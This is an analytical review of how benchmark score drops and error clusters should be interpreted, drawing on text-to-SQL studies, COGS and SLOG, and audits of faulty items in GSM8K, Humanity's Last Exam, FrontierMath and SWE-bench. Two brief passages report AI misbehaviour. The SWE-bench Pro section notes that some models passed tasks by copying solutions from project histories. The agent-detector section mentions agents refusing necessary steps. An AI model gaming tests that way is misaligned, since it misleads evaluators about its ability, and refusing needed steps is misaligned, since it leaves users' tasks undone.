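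Deleting the responsible value could raise Gemini's accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points, because the model failed on at most 0.335% of the versions of the template with the area of 35. The breakdown also gives shares of the failures, not of an accuracy drop, because there is no in-distribution score to compare with.

### Database questions with added joins and altered names

Altered tests provide such a comparison, though the original test is only a proxy for in-distribution data. Many of these tests use text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query written in SQL. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the percentage of queries that return the same result as the reference query. Dr.Spider (2023), an early example, applies 17 types of alteration to questions and queries so that researchers can score each type separately.

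In *SQLMorph*, Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of alteration on BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The first adds a join, which combines data from another table. A program changes the reference query, and a language model then rewrites the question to match. They kept the 58 of 6,873 expanded queries that had a new pattern of joins. These 58 came from 30 original questions. They ran three text-to-SQL systems, all using GPT-4o. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

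| System | Accuracy, 30 original questions | Accuracy, 58 expanded questions | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 63.3% | 44.8% | 11 | 5 | −10.3 |
| DIN-SQL | 60.0% | 32.8% | 14 | 3 | −19.0 |
| MAC-SQL | 40.0% | 39.7% | 5 | 10 | +8.6 |

Malekpour and colleagues put the loss at up to 20%, but the average scores fell by 18.5, 27.2 and 0.3 points. The matched comparison gives smaller losses, and even a gain for MAC-SQL, because the original questions that led to several expanded ones were harder than average. So part of the apparent effect of the joins comes from a change in the mix of questions. Only DIN-SQL's imbalance, 14 against 3, is hard to attribute to chance. Malekpour and colleagues also found that seven of the 58 rewritten questions had lost their intended meaning, which is more than CHESS's net loss of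 six questions.

A larger sample gives better evidence that joins make queries harder. Malekpour and colleagues took 480 of the expanded queries, 120 each with one, two, three and four joins, and kept the number of conditions and output columns the same across the groups. All three systems did worse with every additional join.

The join itself may not be the only cause, since a question about more tables also leads the system to retrieve more background information. To separate the two, Malekpour and colleagues replaced the expanded questions that DIN-SQL had failed with the original ones, leaving the retrieved information unchanged. DIN-SQL then succeeded on 55% of the failures with one join but only 24% of those with four. The successes suggest that the added join caused those failures. The remaining failures could come from the extra information or from the difficulty of the original questions,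 which the experiment doesn't separate.

The added joins often produce patterns that are rare in the original benchmark. About 52% of the 58 expanded queries link their tables in a ring, compared with 0.27% of the queries in BIRD. Even if accuracy on those BIRD queries fell by 27 points, BIRD's overall score would fall by less than 0.1 points. The effect on overall accuracy could be much larger at a company whose databases often need such queries.

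The second alteration replaces table and column names with abbreviations, such as *WtTp* for *WaterTemperature*. The table shows the accuracy loss in percent.

| Where the names changed | CHESS | MAC-SQL | DIN-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.0 | 11.1 | 9.2 |
| Database only | 6.7 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| Both | 8.8 | 11.7 | 23.9 |

The largest loss is again higher than the 17% given in the summary. Malekpour and colleagues included only questions that each system had originally answered correctly, so the scores could only fall. Some of the loss would probably have appeared if they had rerun the questions unaltered. The results suggest that DIN-SQL depends more on readable names in the database than the other two systems do. They don't identify a small group of questions that causes the loss, because the alteration applies to the whole test.

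### The same questions in other SQL dialects

Database systems use slightly different versions of SQL, called dialects. For example, the year of a date is `YEAR(date_col)` in MySQL and `toYear(date_col)` in ClickHouse. Most text-to-SQL benchmarks use SQLite, and Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026), in *PolySQL*, tested whether the scores carry over to five other dialects. They copied the databases to each system and ran the model's query there and the reference query in SQLite. They then removed differences in format and compared the results, so they didn't have to translate the reference queries.

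They tested 16 models on 300 questions, with a few instructions about each dialect in the prompt. They report an average drop of 10.1%, but the scores in their table give a drop of 12.3 points, from 48.8% on SQLite to 36.5% on the other dialects. Including SQLite in the second average would give a drop of 10.2 points, which may explain the difference.

The loss is spread almost evenly over the five dialects. It ranges from 11.0 points on MySQL to 13.9 on BigQuery, so each dialect accounts for between 18% and 23% of the total. Excluding BigQuery would reduce the average drop only from 12.3 to 11.9 points.

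Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model, is an exception to the average pattern. It lost 21.5 points on ClickHouse but only 3.6 to 7.2 on each of the other dialects. ClickHouse accounts for 53% of Granite's loss, and excluding that dialect would reduce the model's average drop from 8.1 to 4.7 points. As with T5 and LLaMA on SLOG, an analyst has to break down the drop separately for each model.

### Grouping questions by what they contain

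Another approach leaves the questions as they are and sorts them by their features. In *SQLSpace*, Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose features such as "includes a subquery" and "contains subordinate clauses". They removed duplicates, leaving 187 features, and had GPT-4o judge which ones applied to each question and its reference query. They then grouped 2,568 questions from BIRD and Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark, into 14 clusters, each containing questions with similar features. The grouping doesn't use the tested model's answers, so the clusters meet the definition of a structure, though only loosely. Two of the researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments and found about 73% correct.

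All 13 models in the study did badly on the same two clusters, one of which contains questions with complex conditions and technical jargon. GPT-4o scored 27.4% and 33.1% on them, compared with 56.8% overall. But the two clusters make up 15% of the questions and account for only 25% of GPT-4o's errors. Deleting them would raise its score to 61.6%. Its errors are therefore fairly spread out, at least across these clusters. Mislabeled features could hide some concentration, because they put questions in the wrong clusters, which brings the clusters' scores closer together.

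The clusters also explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on Spider and 43.7% on BIRD. Applying its accuracy on each cluster to each benchmark's mix of questions predicts 65.9% for Spider and 50.6% for BIRD, which accounts for about 15 points of the 32-point difference. The true effect of the mix is probably smaller, because some clusters contain almost only BIRD questions and their scores also reflect anything else that makes BIRD harder, such as its more complex databases.

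### Constructions with the same syntax and different meanings

In "I brushed my hair smooth", the brushing makes the hair smooth. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same sequence of noun phrase, verb, noun phrase and adjective, but the burying doesn't make the scholars alive. To interpret both correctly, a reader has to combine the pattern with knowledge about the words in it.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this by giving each model a sentence and a statement, such as "Burying the scholars caused them to be alive", and asking whether the sentence supports or contradicts the statement. The first set has 435 items based on eight familiar constructions, often with unusual words in them. The second has 99 items based on five constructions that look like some of the first eight but have different meanings. The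 table shows percent accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt.

| | Familiar constructions | Same syntax, different meaning | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 | 30 |
| o1 | 90 | 46 | 44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 52 | 22 |
| People | 90 | 83 | 7 |

The second set may be slightly harder for both humans and models, but that can't explain most of the models' drop in accuracy. The human figures come from very few people, since they measure how often one author's answers agreed with another's. Scivetti and colleagues tested o1 on only part of the data to limit the cost.

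All five constructions in the second set scored lower than their counterparts in the first, so the loss isn't due to one odd construction. If we combine the two sets into one benchmark, the second has 19% of the items but 44% of GPT-4o's errors. Removing the second set raises GPT-4o's score from 82% to 88%. As with the types in COGS, these figures depend on the relative sizes of the two sets.

Adding three solved examples from the first set raised GPT-4o's accuracy on that set to 96%, but its accuracy on the second set stayed at 57%. The examples all showed familiar meanings, so they may have encouraged the wrong interpretation of the second set. Examples of the less familiar constructions would have better tested whether GPT-4o could learn the distinction from the prompt.

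Scivetti and colleagues think that the models have learned a strong link between each pattern and its most common meaning. This is plausible, but they had neither the training data nor a corpus with these constructions labeled, so they couldn't count how often each one occurs. The models have presumably seen many sentences with both meanings. If so, the problem is choosing between two known meanings of a structure, unlike in COGS, where the modified subjects are missing from the training data.

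### Input structures and types of mistake

Some error breakdowns group failures by what went wrong in the output, so a large category doesn't show that a few structures cause most of the failures. Perlitz and colleagues collected queries that were correct on SQLite but wrong in another dialect, and asked a language model to assign each failure to a category. It put 61.2% under wrong filtering or logic and 7.7% under dialect syntax. In a check of 100 failures, its labels matched human labels 90% of the time.

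"Wrong filtering" describes a mistake in the model's query, and one can't tell from a question whether the model will make it. The 61.2% therefore doesn't mean that a certain kind of question causes most of the drop. Because the category contains only failures, it has no accuracy, and its share of the errors can't be compared with a share of the test items. Deleting it from the test would mean deleting items because the model answered them wrongly.

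The same type of mistake can come from different input structures. gpt-oss miscalculated two sevenths of 84, and Gemini miscalculated 35 × 43. Both made arithmetic errors, but different parameter values triggered them. A single input structure can also lead to several types of mistake. When Malekpour and colleagues inspected the failures on queries with added joins, most involved the joins, but others had the wrong output columns, the wrong grouping, or duplicate rows the query should have removed.

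The size of an error category also depends on the rules for assigning errors to it. Perlitz and colleagues instructed their classifier to look for logic errors before syntax errors and to count confusion about data types as a logic error. A query that adds 7 to a date column as if the dates were numbers therefore counts as a logic error, although a programmer might call this a difference between dialects. They conclude that changing the dialect impairs the models' reasoning, but some of the 61.2% may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the stricter type rules of other systems.

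Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, applied this kind of classification on a much larger scale. They sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, a language model compared the wrong answer with the reference and with correct answers from other models, then described the first major error. It then grouped these descriptions into 17 categories. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by the omission of something the task required, wrong calculations, and misidentified objects or concepts.

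This ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. Unit conversion errors rank near the bottom, but they might rank much higher in a collection of physics problems. The sampling gives more weight to models and datasets with more failures. Counting only the first major error simplifies the classification but leaves out later mistakes that would have made the answer wrong on their own.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that classifying test items by topic or difficulty can't show why a model fails, because a model can get a differential equation wrong by misreading the question or by making an arithmetic mistake. But their error categories don't show which items a model will get wrong, so using both classifications would be more informative. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 failures are queries with the wrong filter, and 50 of those 60 occur on questions about dates. A developer could then write new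 questions about dates to test the pattern, and would know to check the filters in the model's queries.

### When removing one type of mistake isn't enough

Even a well-defined and harmful type of mistake may explain little of a low score. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. They trained a detector to catch invented details and wrong choices of tool before the agent acts. For example, if a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, the agent might make one up.

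The detector was tested on 500 tasks similar to its training data and 200 out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks from ToolAlpaca, which is based on real software services. These tasks are OOD relative to the detector's training data, not that of Qwen3-4B, the agent's underlying model. When the detector identified which detail the agent had invented, the agent's success rate rose from 16.4% to 22.1% on the tasks similar to the detector's training data. On the OOD tasks, it stayed near 2% with or without the detector.

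The detector still worked on the OOD tasks, raising the proportion of correct details in the agent's completed actions from 52.5% to 66.8%. But only 27% of the failed OOD runs contained the kind of error it targets. Other runs failed because the agent wrote malformed commands, called tools that didn't exist, refused to take a necessary step, or used the wrong type of data. The OOD conversations averaged 12.4 turns, and several of these problems often occurred in the same run.

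Deleting every failed run that contains a targeted error would raise the success rate only from about 2% to 2.7%, even though deleting only failures biases the estimate upward. If fixing those errors made all of these runs succeed, the rate would reach about 28%. The actual improvement would be smaller, since many of the runs probably contain other errors. In a larger model that made fewer basic mistakes, the targeted errors might account for a larger share of the failures.

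## Audits that remove or repair faulty test items

A model can fail a group of test items because the items are faulty. The reference answer may be wrong, the question may leave out needed information, or an automatic check may reject correct solutions. Fixing such items raises the score without any change to the model, so anyone who finds a cluster of failures has to rule out this explanation first.

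### How faults come to dominate the errors

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and that every model loses the point on them. Their share of a model's errors is then

`share of errors = 5% / (100% − accuracy)`

| Accuracy | Share of errors on faulty items |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 94% | 83% |

Of the six errors that the model at 94% makes per 100 items, only one is on a sound item, and deleting the faulty items would raise its score to 98.9%. As with the structural types in COGS, the faulty items' share of the errors grows because the other errors disappear. A few faulty items that caused only a small share of the errors when a benchmark was new can therefore account for most of them a few years later.

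An accuracy drop is the difference between scores on two tests, so the effect of faulty items depends on which test contains them. Suppose a model gets 95% of the sound ID items and 75% of the sound OOD items right, a drop of 20 points. If 5% of the items in both tests are faulty and the model is marked wrong on all of them, the measured drop shrinks to 19 points. If only the OOD test has the faults, the drop grows to 23.75 points. Faults can easily be limited to the OOD test when a program or a language model creates it by rewriting existing questions, as in the text-to-SQL experiment with added joins.

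The audits below show how removing or repairing faulty items changes a benchmark's score. They don't measure the effect of a distribution shift, because none of the audited benchmarks has an in-distribution counterpart.

### Older benchmarks after cleaning

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older benchmarks, most of which people had stopped using because models scored so high. They gave each question to several language models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers, deleted badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

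In one of the deleted GSM8K questions, Steve eats six cherry tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend. A vine produces three a week, and the question asks how many vines he needs. The answer is 14 if he grows tomatoes only for himself and 21 if he also grows them for his girlfriend. The reference answer is 21.

The table shows four of the benchmarks, with errors averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Faulty | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Reduction |
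|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic stories) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Vendrow and colleagues report the share of model errors caused by faulty test items for 14 benchmarks. On eight of them, the share was more than half. On the Winograd questions, nearly all the errors were genuine mistakes by the models. Programs generated the three logic benchmarks, so these had few or no faults.

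In the GSM8K row, cleaning removed only about five errors per model, although 27 questions were faulty, so a typical model gave the reference answer to most of the faulty questions. It may have read ambiguous questions the same way their writers did.

After the cleaning, almost all 24 models still made mistakes on almost every benchmark except the simplest arithmetic ones. Vendrow and colleagues found two patterns among these genuine errors. The first came from a single question that asked which of two events happened second. Several models worked out the order correctly but answered with the first event. To test the pattern, the researchers generated 50 new questions of this form and asked each with the events in both orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small failed more than 85% of the time, compared with the 50% failure rate expected from guessing.

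The second pattern is that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. Asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, it correctly divided to get 737, then said that one can't have a fraction of a bus and answered 738. On new questions of this kind, it made the same mistake about 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had more divisors.

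Testing on new questions avoids the circular step of measuring a pattern on the same errors used to define it. But neither pattern explains much of a benchmark score. The question about the order of events is one of 209 in its cleaned benchmark, so deleting it would change a model's score by less than half a percentage point. All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

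### Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam

Faults are harder to find when the questions require expert knowledge. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and explanation separately, and several language models attempted each item to help reveal suspicious ones. The reviewers approved 668 items without changes. For items that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, language models suggested others, and in-house experts made the final choice, producing 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or nobody available had the right knowledge.

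A computer science item was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model did both jobs. The reference answer was less than 1, because of small numerical differences between computations on the hardware. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that applied the algorithm correctly would have been marked wrong.

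Zhai and colleagues say in summary that correction raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on the whole benchmark and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer was wrong, though their table shows overall gains of 7.8 to 11.5 points for seven models. The table below lists the accuracy of four of these models, in percent, on the text-only questions. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that scores on the uncorrected items stayed the same.

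| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Faulty items, original | Faulty items, corrected | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

The ratio of the two gains implies that about 26% of the test items were faulty. Zhai and colleagues revised 46% of the items, but some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score. The faulty items accounted for about 34% of GPT-5.2's errors. Most of its errors were on other items because its accuracy was still low. The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the ranking of the seven models unchanged.

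All the models did better on the corrected items than on the others, Grok by 19 points. The corrected questions may simply be easier. The other items also seem to include the uncertain ones, some of which are probably faulty. The corrections may also have favored answers that models tend to give, since models had suggested some of them. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made every final decision, but the scores can't show whether the corrections were biased in this way. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained about as much as the others, so there is no sign that the corrections favored it.

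The faults were also spread unevenly across subjects. Correcting them raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, so a breakdown of the original scores by subject would have made the models look weaker in these fields than they were.

### Deleting an item or repairing it

Deletion requires knowing only that an item is faulty, while repair requires knowing how to put it right. The two can also lead to different scores. If f is the fraction of faulty items, r the accuracy on the sound items and q the accuracy on the faulty items after repair, then

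`score after deletion = r`

`score after repair = (1 − f) × r + f × q`

Deletion and repair give the same score only if the model is as accurate on the repaired items as on the rest. In HLE, 26% of the items are faulty. GPT-5.2 scores 52.5% on those items after repair and 40.0% on the rest, so deletion would give 40.0% and repair gives 43.3%. Deletion also changes the mix of items. If most of the faulty items are in physics, deleting them reduces the share of physics in the test, whereas repair preserves the original proportions.

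Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, both corrected and removed faulty problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a corrected version in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, the hardest level. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed.

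In Tier 4, the changes affected 19 of 50 problems. If models had always lost the point on those 19, no model could have scored above 62% on the original version. This limit would not have shown in the results while the best models scored far below it. Low scores alone are not enough to infer how many faults a difficult benchmark has.

### Tests that reject working code

In programming benchmarks, the fault is often in the automatic tests that check a model's code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on reported problems in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the existing code, but not the tests. Engineers screened these tasks for OpenAI in 2024. When the best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

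OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so any solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. In one case, the original code change fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one.

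The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model scored 80.9% and failed all of them, they would account for 86% of its failures. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't clearly call for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software project in question, added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of tasks or their solutions from memory. Solving a faulty task may therefore indicate that the model was trained on the solution, and differences between models' scores may partly reflect how many solutions each was trained on.

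OpenAI recommended that developers use the benchmark SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew this recommendation after a similar audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

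A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails only 19.7%, so if 30% are broken, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Models can also pass by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

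### The bias from auditing only failures

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 did poorly on them. Tests that reject correct solutions are likely to be more common among these tasks than among the other 362. Tests that accept incomplete solutions would be more common among those 362, which o3 solved consistently and OpenAI did not audit.

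Auditing only the items a model fails can overcorrect its score. In an invented example, a benchmark has 900 sound items and 100 faulty ones. A model gets 720 of the sound items right and is marked correct on 50 of the faulty ones, regardless of whether its answers are good, so it scores 77.0%. An audit of its failures finds the other 50 faulty items, and deleting them raises the score to 81.1%. A complete audit would delete all 100 and give 80.0%, the model's accuracy on the sound items. The partial audit gives a higher score because it keeps the faulty items that were marked correct.

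Vendrow and colleagues reduce this problem by reading every question that at least one of several models got wrong. Their audit can catch faulty questions that a particular model got right, but it misses those where all the models agree with a false or doubtful reference answer. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a model's stated confidence could also help reveal faults. After they repaired faulty questions, average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. Checking questions with low confidence might find some faults that checking only wrong answers misses, though it would still overlook those where models are confidently wrong.

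Reviewing every item avoids this bias but takes more work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of every task in that benchmark, which found 15% to 24% unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews give 23% and 25%, leaving out tasks whose tests check too little. The estimates are fairly close, although OpenAI did not review the 445 tasks that its filter had passed.

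### Filtering flawed questions and filtering at random

Deleting faulty items can also change which model comes first. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They used language models to look for three flaws: questions that appear online with their answers, answer choices that give the answer away, and writing errors. For writing errors, they used 19 rules from education research, such as having exactly one correct answer. They then compared ten models on all the questions, on those left after filtering, and on random sets of the same size.

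The table shows the four best models when the filter removes questions with two or more writing errors. It gives accuracy in percent, with each model's rank among the ten in parentheses.

| Model | All questions | After filtering | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8 (1) | 95.8 (2) | 91.6 (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4 (2) | 93.7 (4) | 90.8 (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 (3) | 96.1 (1) | 90.9 (2) |
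| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8 (4) | 95.3 (3) | 89.9 (4) |

Removing questions at random raised GPT-5's average score by 3.8 points, when it should have left the score unchanged. This is probably because Balepur and colleagues drew as many questions from each benchmark as the filter had left there, which changed the mix of benchmarks. HellaSwag, for example, had no questions left, so it disappeared from both the filtered and the random sets. If so, the changed mix explains 3.8 of the 8.0 points that GPT-5 gained from filtering, and removing flawed questions explains only the other 4.2.

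The rank correlation with the full set, where 1 means the same order, was 0.927 after filtering and 0.986 for the random sets. Balepur and colleagues found this difference statistically significant. Filtering out questions that appear online, or those with revealing answer choices, did not change the order.

However, the new first and second places are only 0.3 points apart, and the filter is unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge of writing errors, agreed with human labels on 82% of questions from these benchmarks, while always answering "no error" would have agreed on 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rises from third place to first. If a model tends to judge questions as clear when it can answer them, using that model as a judge would favor it in the ranking.

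The study also found new flaws in benchmarks that others had revised. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and includes extra wrong answers written by language models. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the proportion of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The reference answer is "zero", and one of the supposedly wrong answers is "does not change".

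Balepur and colleagues then asked three language models to repair questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and told them which errors to fix. The share of questions with two or more writing errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a new error.

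## What a concentrated drop says about general capability

Even when the test items are sound, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same scores. On COGS, T5 averaged 97% on the 18 lexical types and scored 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural ones. T5 may have a general ability to interpret new sentences, with a few gaps, or it may lack that ability despite its high lexical average. The low scores may also come mostly from the output format, or from training data that didn't favor the right answer over others.

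### Four readings of T5's scores

T5's gap may be narrow, because it gets so much else right, often after a single training example of the word being tested. Most English speakers also get lost in sentences with several levels of center embedding, and we don't conclude that they don't know English. The structures T5 misses may also matter little in practice, since modified subjects are much rarer than modified objects, at least in speech to children.

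Those who think the ability is missing can reply that a much cruder program would produce almost the same scores. It could store every sentence pattern from the training set with blanks in place of the words, and learn which words can fill which blanks. This program would do well on the lexical types, whose sentence patterns all occur in training, but score zero on the structural types, whose patterns don't. Few people would say it had a general ability to interpret sentences. On this view, only the three structural types test that ability, and T5 fails them.

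The argument that the format caused the drop relies on T5's scores of 95% to 100% on the same three types when it answered questions in English. A model that can correctly answer a question about what burned seems to have understood the sentence. If so, the logical forms test how well it can use a notation that few people use.

T5 could also have failed because the training data fits the narrow rule that only objects take prepositional phrases as well as it fits the general one. If the narrow rule held, the test sentences with modified subjects would be ungrammatical. A score of zero would then show which of two defensible rules T5 adopted, but would be weak evidence about whether it could learn the other.

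These readings can each be partly true, but they predict different results in new experiments.

| Reading | New structures of the same kind | New output formats | Richer training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | High scores on most of them | The same three types fail | A few examples of each missing structure close the gap |
| Missing ability | Scores near zero | The same three types fail | Examples help only with the structures they show |
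| Format | Failures where the answer needs new symbols or a new order | Scores recover in a familiar format | Examples that cover the missing notation are enough |
| Training data | Failures where nothing in training supports the general rule | Failures persist unless the format adds evidence | Varied examples help even with structures still missing |

Experiments on COGS have tested the last two columns, with mixed results. T5 fails the same types when it writes syntax trees or word classes, so the logical notation can't be the whole explanation. Small Transformers handle most modified subjects once they have seen enough other kinds of noun phrase, as expected under the training-data reading. Yao and Koller report, citing a personal communication, that the model that reached 100% with the help of generated examples handled the nesting depths in those examples but nothing deeper. This favors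 the missing-ability reading, though they give no figures.

None of these results distinguishes a narrow gap from a missing ability very well, because both explanations predict the same failures in new formats. Their predictions differ for new structures, which SLOG tests.

### What the score after removal failed to predict

T5 scores 97% on COGS without the three structural types, but that isn't a good estimate of its accuracy on other structures that its training data lacks. It averages 47.7% on the 14 types that are in SLOG but not in COGS. It scores above 90% on four of the 14, below 1% on another four, and between about 25% and 64% on the remaining six.

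These results contradict the narrow-gap reading. If T5 had a general ability with a few gaps, it would do about as well on most of the 14 types as it does on the best four.

The strictest form of the missing-ability reading also fails, because T5 gets those four types almost entirely right. But these types are close to the training data. One nests prepositional phrases to depth 3, and the training set includes depths 2 and 4. The others are questions about subjects and direct objects, and the training set includes simpler questions about both. T5 may be able to extend a pattern slightly without having learned the general rule.

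The two benchmarks are only partly comparable. The 97% comes from lexical types and SLOG has none, so the gap between 97% and 47.7% compares accuracy on different kinds of items. The two T5 models also had different training sets. The scoring rules differ too, but SLOG's is more lenient, so that difference can't explain T5's low average there.

T5 does almost equally badly in both benchmarks on the three structural types they share. But the 14 new types are not a random sample of English structures, and a different set could have given an average well above or below 47.7%. The results on these types can show that the expectation of 97% was wrong, but not what accuracy we should have expected instead.

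More lexical items could not have exposed the problem. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. These observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined before that date is green, but the second implies that all the others are blue.

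Reynolds applies this to a benchmark of legal questions that come with the relevant texts. A high score fits both "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions from supplied texts", and the difference matters when a lawyer needs the model to find current law itself. T5's 97% also fits both "interprets new sentences" and "puts known words into known sentence patterns". Correct outputs for a million more sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog" would support both descriptions equally.

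### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Researchers who design psychological tests call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Its opposite is a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook.

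Validity depends on what someone concludes from a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The paper's own example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence of expert human reasoning, which includes common sense and the ability to adapt.

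Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a benchmark just because it can't support the broadest claim people make from it. T5's lexical score of 97% supports the claim that T5 can write COGS logical forms for familiar sentence patterns with words in new positions. This claim is about a criterion. The claim that T5 can generalize to new structures is about a construct, and needs evidence from several structures and formats.

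Two of the risks they list correspond closely to the dispute over COGS. Coverage deficiency means a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Those who think T5 lacks the general ability would say COGS has this fault, because it has 18 lexical types and only three structural ones. Construct irrelevance means something unrelated to the construct affects the scores, as variable numbers may do in COGS. A benchmark can have both faults, and they can shift the average in opposite directions.

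Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) go further in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, arguing that benchmarks of "general" ability have the same flaw as the museum in the children's book that inspired their title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, in rooms as arbitrary as "The Carrot Room". The creators of GLUE, a well-known test of general language understanding, asked colleagues for task ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. Raji and colleagues accept that the eight or nine remaining tasks can show whether a model generalizes across them, but deny that success on them amounts to understanding language. They don't think adding more tasks would help.

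The criticism of arbitrary selection is strong, but its conclusion may go too far. Every examination samples from a larger subject, and results on a poorly justified sample can still have predictive value. Salaudeen and colleagues note that training methods that improve scores on several benchmarks also tend to improve performance on new tasks. COGS is less open to the criticism than GLUE because linguistic theory guided the choice of its types. But no theory justifies having six lexical types for every structural one, and that ratio determines most of the average.

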